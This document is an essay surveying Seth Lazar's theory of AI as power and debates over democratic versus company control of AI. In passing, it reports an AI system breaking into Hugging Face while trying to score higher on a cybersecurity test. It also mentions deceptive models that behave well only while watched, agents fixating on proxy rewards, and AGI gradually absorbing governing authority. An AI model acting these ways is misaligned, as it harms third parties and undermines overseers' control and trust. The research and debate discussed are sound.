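# Seth Lazar on the democratic governance and regulation of AI

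## Lazar's theory of power and what it demands of AI

Seth Lazar is a political philosopher who treats artificial intelligence as a form of power and asks who may use it to govern other people, and on what terms. His earlier work dealt with the ethics of war and risk. He founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, moved to the School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins University in 2026. The lab's stated aim is to help design institutions that will preserve liberal democratic values as AI spreads. In the 2024–25 academic year, Lazar was also Senior AI Advisor at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech. The institute hired him to bring together researchers, companies, civil society groups and policymakers to address the risks that advanced AI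 poses to democracy. From June 2025, he spent six months as a visiting researcher at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, at a fifth of full time. That post is relevant to assessing his views on AI companies, though the three works that set out his theory of power all predate it.

### Power over people

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power that discussions of technology often conflate. "Power to" is ability. An image generator gives people who cannot draw the power to make illustrations, and the political questions that follow (who gets the tool, how illustrators will earn a living) are mostly about fair distribution. "Power over" is a relation between people. Alice has power over Bob when she can significantly affect his interests, options, or beliefs and desires, and he cannot do the same to her.

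Lazar imagines that Alice wants corporate secrets from Bob, who works for a rival firm. If she breaks his arm, she makes his life worse directly. If she threatens to break it, she removes his option of staying silent unharmed. She could also change what he believes and wants by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. Lazar can accept that even honest persuasion counts as power on this definition because he does not think power is always wrong.

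Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for the automated systems through which some people exercise this kind of power, by substantially determining what others may know and have, and what they can do. Governments use them to allocate welfare and visas. Companies use them in search engines and social media feeds to decide what billions of people see. In Meta's virtual world, Horizons, a four-foot boundary around each avatar makes groping impossible rather than just forbidding it, as an ordinary rule would.

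AI extends the degree, scope and concentration of power. Degree is how much A can do to B. When a lender's software disables a car after one missed payment, the penalty becomes nearly certain, and a more certain penalty, like a more severe one, gives the lender more power over the borrower. Scope is the range of B's choices that A can reach, and it grows as people do more things through software. Concentration is how many people one agent can affect. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Before such tools, nobody could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. Now the chief executive of the firm that owns COMPAS can do so by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. Judges still decide each case, so the executive influences many outcomes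 without controlling any, but no private person had that influence before. Similarly, a platform that nudges each voter by a fraction of a per cent has hardly any power over any one of them, but it could decide an evenly divided election.

Lazar thinks power can do good, because it can protect the weak from the strong and serve social justice. He therefore disagrees with some critics of technology, who write as if naming power were enough to condemn it. But he holds that there is always a presumption against power, which rests on three values. The first is individual liberty, which he understands as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. People subject to power run that risk even if the power is never used. The second is relational equality, in which people treat one another as equals and their institutions support their doing so. The third is collective self-determination,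 a community's ability to shape the terms of its shared life. Good enough ends can override the presumption, as in an emergency, but a moral loss remains. The ends do not justify the power if the powerful could have achieved something comparable by less objectionable means. Outside emergencies, he argues, the powerful should arrange their power so that the objections no longer apply.

### What, how and who

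Lazar argues that people who hold power can justify it only by giving good answers to three questions: what they use it for, how they use it, and who they are to use it. He calls the corresponding standards substantive justification, procedural legitimacy and proper authority. Substantive justification requires worthwhile ends, such as fairness and well-being. Procedural legitimacy requires the powerful to keep within defined limits and follow public rules that treat like cases alike. People must be able to see the evidence against them and defend themselves, and the powerful must be open to challenge and removal. Lazar explains this standard in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, a paper he first presented in 2022. Proper authority is the right to exercise power at all. For the power to govern, Lazar says that right comes from democratic authorisation by the people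 subject to it.

How strict the last two standards are depends on the stakes. If Bob loves Alice and she does not love him, she has power over him, but whom she loves is entirely up to her. The standards are strictest for governing power, the ability to make, apply and enforce the rules by which a community or institution runs.

A made-up case shows that a good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A welfare agency buys software that detects overpayments. Audits find almost no false accusations, and the agency spends the recovered money on people in greater need. The agency has a strong answer to the "what" question.

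One recipient then gets a demand for $2,000. The letter cites no rule or evidence, because the vendor treats its model as a trade secret, and the official who hears her appeal sees only the same score. She does owe the money, but the agency still fails on "how", because nothing in the procedure would have protected her if she had not owed it, and the public cannot hold the agency to rules it cannot see.

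Suppose it fixes these problems by publishing the rules, disclosing the evidence and hearing appeals properly. Someone reading the rules might then discover that the vendor's engineers, while turning the statute into code, had decided for themselves how much unreported income counts as fraud. Their threshold may be wiser than the one a legislature would have picked, but the system still fails on "who" because nobody with the right to authorize that choice had done so.

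The nearest real case, Australia's "Robodebt" system, was flawed from the start. It sent out thousands of automated debt notices, and its errors fell hardest on the people least able to bear them. Lazar's main complaint is procedural, that the system applied an income-averaging rule it was not entitled to apply. Google and Apple exercised power for better ends during the COVID-19 pandemic, when contact-tracing apps could work well on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that the two firms had built. The firms chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed into health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar objects that they made this choice for everyone, when it belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries. He leaves aside whether they struck the right balance.

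Not every philosopher will accept this. Richard Arneson, whom Lazar cites, defends a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy, and on such a view little about the repaired fraud detector remains objectionable. Lazar replies that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator, just because he is a dictator. This example won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share the intuition. He adds that illegitimate power is unlikely to stay wise for long. An instrumentalist can accept this, but only by treating the "how" and "who" standards as safeguards for the "what". Those two standards have independent force only if equality and self-rule matter apart from their results.

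If they do, much work on AI ethics and safety is incomplete. A company that "aligns" a model with human values, training it to behave as people would want, has addressed only the "what" question. Lazar thinks participatory design, in which the company asks the public for its views, is worthwhile but insufficient as long as the company keeps the final decision. The company may ignore these democratic inputs, whereas under democratic control the public sets the agenda and makes the binding choice through institutions answerable to it.

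Lazar takes this point furthest with AI systems that would themselves govern. He says an AI system holds power in its own right if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone's effective control. It need not be conscious. Even if such a system were perfectly benevolent, a community that handed its government over to it would have given up governing itself. He concludes that researchers should work to prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI systems rather than try to make them safe enough to deploy, at least until someone shows how they could hold power legitimately. The argument does not apply to a very capable system that an accountable public body can direct and switch off. Such a system would face the same three questions as any other tool of power.

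### Explanations for the community

Citizens cannot judge "how" and "who" if they cannot find out how decisions came about. Lazar therefore derives a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.

Part of the argument is that nobody can hold officials to rules without knowing whether they follow them. The other part compares authorisation with consent. Uninformed consent counts for little, and people can withdraw consent only if they can tell that it is in force. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you did not drop. She cannot show that she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her some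 and failed. A sceptic could say that she has authority but cannot prove it. Lazar needs the stronger claim that she has none, because he holds that authority consists partly in publicity. On either view, an agency with a secret algorithm has a problem, because it cannot show that it has authority.

The powerful owe these explanations primarily to the political community, and only secondarily to the person subject to their power. The welfare recipient who really did owe $2,000 may have no valid complaint about the result, but her fellow citizens still do, because the agency used their authority in a way they could not check.

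The agency therefore need not explain every decision, as long as it can explain its system on demand. If openness would help people game the system, or help a military enemy, the agency can explain itself to elected representatives in private. It also doesn't have to explain the mathematics of a neural network. Lazar wants to know which rules the system applied, what data its makers trained it on, and whether changing only a person's race, or making a trivial change to the input, would have changed the outcome. He also wants to be able to trace each decision through the people responsible for it back to the public. Online copyright enforcement shows why this matters. Governments have left the task to platforms, which face liability if they remove too little, so their filters predictably remove too much. In effect the platforms are rewriting copyright law without permission, which only an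 explanation of the filters can reveal.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar accepts the example but argues that the same reasoning does not extend to pre-trial detention. Researchers can test drugs in randomised trials, and patients have good grounds to trust doctors whose interests match their own. Decisions to detain defendants can't be checked in the same way, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

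Most writers on the subject defend something different, an individual's right to an explanation. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, grounds that right in people's need to understand decisions in order to stand up for themselves, and Lazar regards her argument as complementary to his. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), both affiliates of Lazar's lab, deny in *No right to an explanation* that there is any such general right. They argue that an explanation of a single decision or of a whole system is in most cases superfluous, impossible to get, or worse than some alternative at securing the goods it is meant to secure. They think cases in which only an explanation would catch an injustice are too rare to support a right. Their objection about whole systems comes close to applying to Lazar's own position, but for him explanation is a condition of legitimate rule, not one of several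 routes to some further good. His position is more vulnerable on feasibility. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can yield the explanations people want from them. Most of Lazar's list concerns institutions, which can keep records, but he also asks for evidence that a system relies on the features that ought to matter, and that is hard to supply for the largest models.

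Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) raise a newer challenge in *All you need is…. justification*. They argue that an algorithm that can show why its decision is correct serves procedural fairness at least as well as a transparent one. That may be true for the welfare recipient, since a demonstration that she owes the money gives her something definite to contest, but it would not reveal who set the fraud threshold.

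### Companies that govern

*Governing the Algorithmic City*, which Lazar developed from a 2023 lecture at Stanford and published in 2025, applies the theory to private firms. The "city" is the network of social relations that run through software such as feeds, marketplaces, search engines and chatbots. Lazar defines governing as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms that constitute a community or institution. By that definition, the firms behind this software govern their users. A company that trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests also governs its users, because training the model this way removes options from them.

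Firms also govern through software, which can make a forbidden act impossible without announcing any rule, whereas law generally has to be public to work and leaves people able to disobey. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose designers have removed every option they dislike. The city needs no police and no duty to obey, but its inhabitants could still ask what gave the designers the right to remove those options. They would also have lost the chance to resist, and Lazar counts that chance among the conditions of legitimate rule.

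Lazar argues that a body can follow good procedures and still lack the right to govern. The Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about what users may post, often reaches reasonable decisions by what he considers impeccable procedures. But he argues that it lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

Lazar concedes that platforms hold less power than states, which can imprison people and send them to war. He gives less weight to the reply that dissatisfied users can leave, because most people cannot give up digital life altogether, and a choice between two badly governed platforms does not give either one authority. He thinks a democratic state can lend a platform authority by regulating it, but only in part, because platforms cross borders and many of their users cannot vote in the state that regulates them. His own standard faces the same difficulty,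 since it requires authorisation by the people a platform governs, who may number in the billions and live under dozens of governments. He leaves largely open how they could give it.

Lazar consistently treats algorithms as one part of a "sociotechnical assemblage" that also includes hardware, human labour and material resources. A sociotechnical approach to AI assesses a system together with the people, institutions, incentives and power relations around it. Technical AI safety, by contrast, tries to prevent harm mainly by changing or testing the model.

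## Who should define what counts as safe AI

In July 2023, Lazar put the case for the sociotechnical approach to a wider audience in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a *Science* editorial written with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They observed that the rapid spread of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had led many people to look to the field of AI safety for answers. AI companies said they were investing heavily in it, even as they cut their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from products already in use. Governments had begun to spend too. Britain had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning an AI safety summit. The young field was therefore settling its priorities just as the money arrived, and its prevailing agenda was technical. Lazar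 and Nelson judged that agenda inadequate to the critical questions and concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

A purely technical agenda could miss some harms. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and double-book those slots. Engineers could make the predictions accurate and the software secure. But if people miss appointments mostly because they can't get time off work, the hospital would make its poorest patients wait longest, even though the model works correctly. The harm would come from the booking policy, and somebody would have to decide whether it counts as a safety failure.

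Lazar opened a workshop at Stanford in November 2023 by saying that the best hope of setting goals like "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power, as Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already called safety a vague notion and argued that a technology needs continuing citizen participation to be safe for everyone it affects. Some technical researchers agree. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) warns colleagues who want a research area that is sure to help, however others apply it, that "no such field exists".

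### Failures inside the model

Technical researchers can accept all this and still insist that some failures lie in the model, where no public process can repair them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example in which an agent receives a large reward for reaching a final goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state with little reward. To reach the final goal, it must pass through an intermediate goal that is useful only as a step. If the designer's only mistake is to give the intermediate goal a twentieth of the final reward, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there, because a modest reward at every step yields a higher average than a large one received very rarely. Even if a parliament had unanimously approved the final goal, the agent would still not pursue it.

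Deception raises a similar problem. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a common worry that observing models' behavior won't provide strong enough guarantees as the models act more independently, because a deceptive model might behave well while it is being watched. Some researchers therefore try to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Voters can demand and fund this research, but they can't replace it with a vote.

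A broad definition of safety may also erode political support for safety work. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, someone who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee worries about grouping content moderation, which is inherently political, with preventing bioweapons, which is not. If conservatives come to take "AI safety" to mean "woke AI", the work that nearly everyone supports could suffer. Narrow definitions can be political too. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that once people see AI as a race with China, restrictions on advanced chips start to look like safety measures. The resulting tensions may add to existential risk, and calling the restrictions safety measures hides that trade-off.

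Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. On this definition, bias and privacy belong to the field as much as engineered pandemics do. They show that many researchers and organisations define the field similarly but treat it as mainly about future catastrophes, or as a branch of engineering. If they are right, the two camps in this dispute share an aim and differ over priorities, which they could debate by asking how bad each harm is and how much a given project would reduce it. There are signs of this happening. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include well-known technical safety researchers, finds significant overlap in what the camps want.

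This settlement leaves part of Lazar's complaint unanswered. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions of power and legitimacy outside AI safety because such questions are not naturally about reducing harm, and they cite his work as their example. They add that safety research usually takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that someone can measure it. Somebody has to make those judgements first. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, researchers asked 272 international experts which AI risks matter most and who is responsible for addressing them. Experts are well placed to estimate how likely a cyberattack is, but they have no special authority to decide how much privacy a society should give up to prevent one. Better priorities could settle most of the dispute, which is over which harms get attention, but they would leave open the question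 in Lazar and Nelson's title, "AI safety on whose terms?"

### A theorem about what designers leave out

The Stanford workshop, which Lazar co-organised, brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described AI safety as a close-knit community with its own forums, forecasts and prize competitions, and strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These ties helped the field grow quickly but risked shutting out people who didn't share its outlook. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT made the most interesting argument for including them, which he drew from technical AI safety itself.

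Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about several features of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. The person is better off with more of any feature, but resources are limited, and once the system reaches that limit, it can increase one feature only by reducing another. The objective puts no value on the omitted features, so the system can reduce them without lowering its score on that objective, which frees resources for the included features. If this process settles, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum.

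Their illustration is a social media feed with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement will end with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. Having 5 of all four would have given 20. The total can rise at first, while the system uses up spare resources, so early results may look good.

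The general theorem has a harsher conclusion. Under two conditions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever features the designer picked and however the system optimises. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one feature the designer left out must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage.

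At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to people instead of features. It implies that if each person cares about something different and a recommender system leaves out what one of them cares about, that person eventually ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the gains. Some in the audience doubted how well the mathematics fits real systems, and pointed out that the conclusion may fail if the features are not independent. For example, city and country users both want accurate flood warnings, so a system built only for city users may still help country users. The people most at risk are those whose interests compete with the interests the system is built to serve.

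Even where the argument works, it proves less about democracy than it seems to. It requires the system's objective to include everyone's interests, but a well-informed engineer could in principle include them without asking anybody. People usually know their own interests better than engineers do, which is a good reason to consult them about what the system is for, but it doesn't settle who has the right to decide. The theorem also applies to any incomplete list of interests, including one the public has voted on, and consultation makes the list longer without completing it.

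Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything its objective doesn't mention, which is hard when nobody can list those things. The other is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals. They prove that revision can guarantee steady improvement if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with people's reactions, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. A public that could keep revising the rules would come closer to meeting these conditions than one that a company consulted once.

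### Two trials of public input

Two teams at the workshop had tried asking. Both worked with AI companies, and both collected rules for how a chatbot should behave.

For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited 44 people from four groups with a history of marginalisation in the United States: women, African Americans, Latinas and Latinos, and Southeast Asians. The team held eight 90-minute online discussions, two per group. Participants rated sample conversations in which a chatbot's answers were neither plainly fine nor plainly offensive, discussed them with a professional moderator, and then rated them again. Two of the researchers turned the participants' objections and suggestions into 38 rules, and outside experts checked whether the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

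The team compared these rules with those that developers had published for three models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Sorted by theme, impartiality accounted for 21% of the community's rules, 4% of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Harmlessness made up 11% of the community's rules and between 30% and 73% of the developers'. Participants also wanted chatbots to cite sources for factual statements and admit uncertainty more often. They didn't bring up human rights or existential risk, both of which appear in Claude's rules. This is only weak evidence that they didn't care about those topics, because the researchers had built the sample conversations around toxic speech, not around risks such as chatbots seeking power. The study shows that different people write different rules, but the researchers didn't train a model on them, so it's unclear whether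 the differences would have changed a chatbot's behaviour.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to involve the public in choosing the principles used to train a language model. It builds on Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model uses it to judge possible answers during training. Anthropic had previously written its own constitution. With a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, it now asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

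To choose among the statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, but put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. It also focused more on what the model should do than on what it should avoid.

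The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, though the differences were fairly small. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, a difference that was barely statistically significant. On political questions, the public model's answers were a little less similar than the standard model's to those of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it declined to answer more often, but people who ask for an impartial chatbot may not want one that shares their opinions.

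These results show that public input need not make a model worse, but they are weaker evidence on whether the public got what it asked for. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) reports that researchers had still not investigated how far such models follow any specific principle.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly guards against this, since a smaller group can block a statement by rejecting it. But it protects only groups that the software detects. If 5% of one group rejects a rule and everyone else accepts it, the rule scores 0.95 and passes easily, even if that 5% consists of the people it would hurt most. STELA avoids this problem by seeking out minorities, but 44 people cannot speak for them, and someone still has to choose which minorities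 to include, as when one person at the workshop asked about the white working class.

A more basic objection at the workshop was that an AI developer had organised the deliberation and its own researchers had written the rules. This objection largely applies to Anthropic's experiment too, in which the researchers supplied the first 21 statements, removed those they judged irrelevant and decided how many ideas to keep. They explained these choices openly, and most look reasonable, but the participants gave input without having democratic control. Citizens can go to court over their country's constitution or refuse to obey it, and the audience asked what the equivalent would be for a chatbot's constitution. Many also thought public input at this stage comes too late, because the developer has already built the underlying model.

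Later work has repeated these complaints on a larger scale. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed ten pilot schemes that OpenAI had funded with $100,000 each. OpenAI wanted methods that could handle at least 500 people, and most teams responded with similar designs, in which a representative sample voted on statements and the organisers extracted points of consensus. The results did not bind the company. Moats and Ganguly also held a small discussion with teachers in Kolkata, whom they expected to complain of cultural bias. The teachers were more worried that if ChatGPT wrote similar quiz questions for schools across the country, pupils would learn to predict them. One informal conversation proves little, but it does show how easily an organiser can pick the wrong question, since a vote on the researchers' list of cultural harms would have missed this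 concern.

### Language models in democratic decisions

Several OpenAI-funded teams used language models to run the consultation. One had a chatbot question people about their reasons and condense their replies into statements of value for others to vote on. If this worked well, governments might use it for far more than AI policy. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) consider three uses of these models: summarising what people say, aggregating their opinions about the summaries, and predicting how they would vote on choices they have never seen.

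Lazar and Manuali have two main objections to using language models to automate parts of the democratic process. Some parts are valuable apart from the results they produce, and automating them would destroy that value even if the results stayed the same. Other parts are necessary in practice because people who disagree deeply and have unequal power need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their competing interests, and a model's synthesis of their views can't replace those procedures. Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models away from formal democratic decisions. They are more hopeful about using them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

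A government consultation falls between the two, because the replies inform a decision without making it. Suppose a ministry asks whether employers may use AI to screen job applicants, and 40,000 people respond. A language model condenses the replies into two pages. The summary includes the majority view, which is approval if employers protect applicants' privacy, but omits 30 replies from deaf people who say that video-interview software marks them down. Better models and careful audits could make such serious mistakes rare, so Lazar and Manuali's argument has to work even if the summary is perfect.

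Whether a model's summary of the letters is enough depends on what the consultation is for. If the ministry only wants information, a perfect summary provides it. If citizens are also entitled to have someone in government consider their reasons, a minister who reads only the summary has skipped part of the job. A defender of the software will reply that ministers never read 40,000 letters, and that the model should be compared with the junior officials who have always sorted and condensed them, often badly.

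That is a strong reply, and I think it defeats a blanket ban on such summaries.

A single model may make the same mistake in every consultation, whereas many officials make different ones. In Lazar's terms, a ministry that relies on the model concentrates power in the company that trained it.

The ministry could use the same software in a way that fits Lazar and Manuali's hopes for public debate. It could publish the replies, with names removed, and let anyone search and group them with a language model of their choice. A journalist might then find the 30 deaf applicants, and a charity could check the official summary against the originals. The minister would still have to make the decision and defend it in public.

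Using a model to predict people's opinions is harder to defend. People who answer consultations are rarely typical, so the ministry might want a model to estimate what everyone else would have said. This could give it a more accurate picture of public opinion, but it would attribute opinions to people who had never expressed them and had no chance to correct them. An ordinary opinion poll would address the same problem by asking people what they think.

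## Company self-regulation or democratic control

The Americans who helped write rules for Anthropic's chatbot could say how it should behave, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful systems at all. Lazar and Alex Pascal, who had helped lead the Biden administration's policy work on AI and democracy, take up that earlier question in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024). They ask whether a democracy should let anyone pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a non-biological system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median human.

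### Whether to build it

Lazar argues that building AGI is a choice, since societies have slowed or stopped technologies before, as with human cloning. He argues that a few people at a few companies should not make that choice alone, because it would affect everyone and in a democracy the people are sovereign.

Human cloning is an easy precedent because few people wanted to do it and there was little money in it, whereas AI developers expect enormous revenues. In early 2024 the best models were far from AGI, but Lazar's MINT Lab now says that AGI already exists under some definitions. The public's choice is now less about whether to start developing it than whether to continue, though the same argument applies to each more powerful generation of models.

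Some AI companies have set up boards with a duty to consider more than shareholders' interests. Lazar and Pascal call these experiments well-intentioned but say a board can't adequately represent the societies that AGI would transform. Guardrails aren't enough either, because a rule that AGI must pass certain tests before release presupposes that somebody will build it.

Democratic inputs are not enough either, because the company decides beforehand which questions to open up. Anthropic, for example, let people vote on principles for a chatbot but not on how to choose and filter its training data. Lazar and Pascal expect the public interest to conflict with investors' returns on that issue, among others.

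When that happens, they think, investors with tens of billions of dollars at stake will set the company's agenda, whatever its formal structure. Their example is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days. The case only partly supports their claim, because although investors pressed for Altman's return, so did nearly all of OpenAI's staff, who threatened to leave. But the argument doesn't need this premise, since a company with no investors would still lack the authority to make the choice for everyone else.

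Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide explicitly whether to proceed. If the public says yes, they want deep democratic oversight of development and an AI "public option", meaning a publicly funded developer alongside the private ones. The National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing power and data, could lead towards one, but they think it would need roughly ten times the commitment and ambition.

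A public option would not by itself stop AGI, because a public laboratory could obey voters who rejected it while private rivals carried on. If voters accepted AGI, the laboratory would give the state its own experts and could build useful systems that no investor would pay for, but it might also become another competitor in the race. The proposal therefore depends mostly on binding oversight, the part Lazar and Pascal describe least. They don't explain what form the public decision would take, or how one country's decision would affect developers in another.

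### Handing over the controls

Lazar and Pascal think AGI could end democracy even if a democracy votes for it and engineers make it safe and controllable. A system that outperformed most people at all cognitive tasks would probably also be better at designing, applying and enforcing rules. Schools, workplaces and the agencies that run health care, policing and elections would have good reason to hand it that work. If it did the work well, people would be tempted to let it choose which problems to tackle, and then to let it set society's priorities. Eventually, with new threats arising faster than people could understand them, a community might give it blanket authority to act.

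One objection is that the public can take these tasks back. Democracies let central banks set interest rates, and they remain democracies partly because legislatures can change the banks' mandates. Lazar and Pascal reply that decades of research show that automating a task and relying on people to step in at critical moments doesn't work. People predictably fail to use the controls they have. The version Harvard published as *AGI and Democracy*, with a mistaken cover date of March 2023, adds that AGI might make this deference worse, "perhaps irreversibly so".

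The automation research applies better to some of these tasks than to others. A pilot whose autopilot fails may have seconds to react, but a parliament that regrets letting AGI draft its housing policy can spend a year hiring planners and rewriting the law. A power grid under attack is closer to the pilot's case, because there is no time to relearn the job.

The public should be able to take a task back from AI without consequences it would find unacceptable. For example, a city might let AGI run its benefits office. Ten years later, the council could still cancel the arrangement by a simple majority. But no council would do so if nobody in the city knew how to assess a claim and 50,000 people would go unpaid for months while new staff learned. If the city had kept a team that decided one claim in twenty by hand, the council could cancel with much less disruption, and it could also notice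 if the system began to go wrong.

Priorities are harder to take back than tasks, because people who rely on the same system for their information may never find out that its priorities have drifted from theirs. Lazar and Pascal's conclusion therefore follows if the public has lost the practical ability to take over again, but delegation alone doesn't establish it. They allow for this when they say AGI could be safe for democracy if human-run institutions were "able and expected" to exercise meaningful control.

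### The case for letting companies lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the fullest recent case for company leadership in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, and whether people keep control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and how well anyone can see its internal workings. The people who know most about these things work at the companies.

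Companies can also move faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who takes a day to say hello. Amodei writes that four years earlier models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and now they write most of the leading AI companies' software. A company can respond to a new danger immediately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

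As that headline suggests, a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is Amodei's own account of his success, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes so hard for staff.

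Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators inside companies. The laws would also prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and slow development at the frontier. But he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. A national vote against AGI would face the same problem, which Lazar and Pascal don't address.

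A company that holds back a dangerous model before any law requires it has a strong claim to the exception that Lazar's theory makes for emergencies. The claim gets weaker the longer the company keeps making such decisions, especially if it also helps to write the law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that Amodei favours regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage by requiring competitors to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

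### Delays, limits and outside reviewers

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He says no incident prompted the delay, and calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

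This delay counts against the claim that investors' money always sets the agenda, particularly since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay that let a competitor overtake the company would be a harder test. But Anthropic chose the new standard and the length of the delay, and it will itself judge whether it has met the standard. After earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

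OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers across the industry agree on limits and use perplexity as their shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, and its "loss" is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

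OpenAI runs this test on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, no developer would cross the first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called for agreed limits with safeguards in place before each step up.

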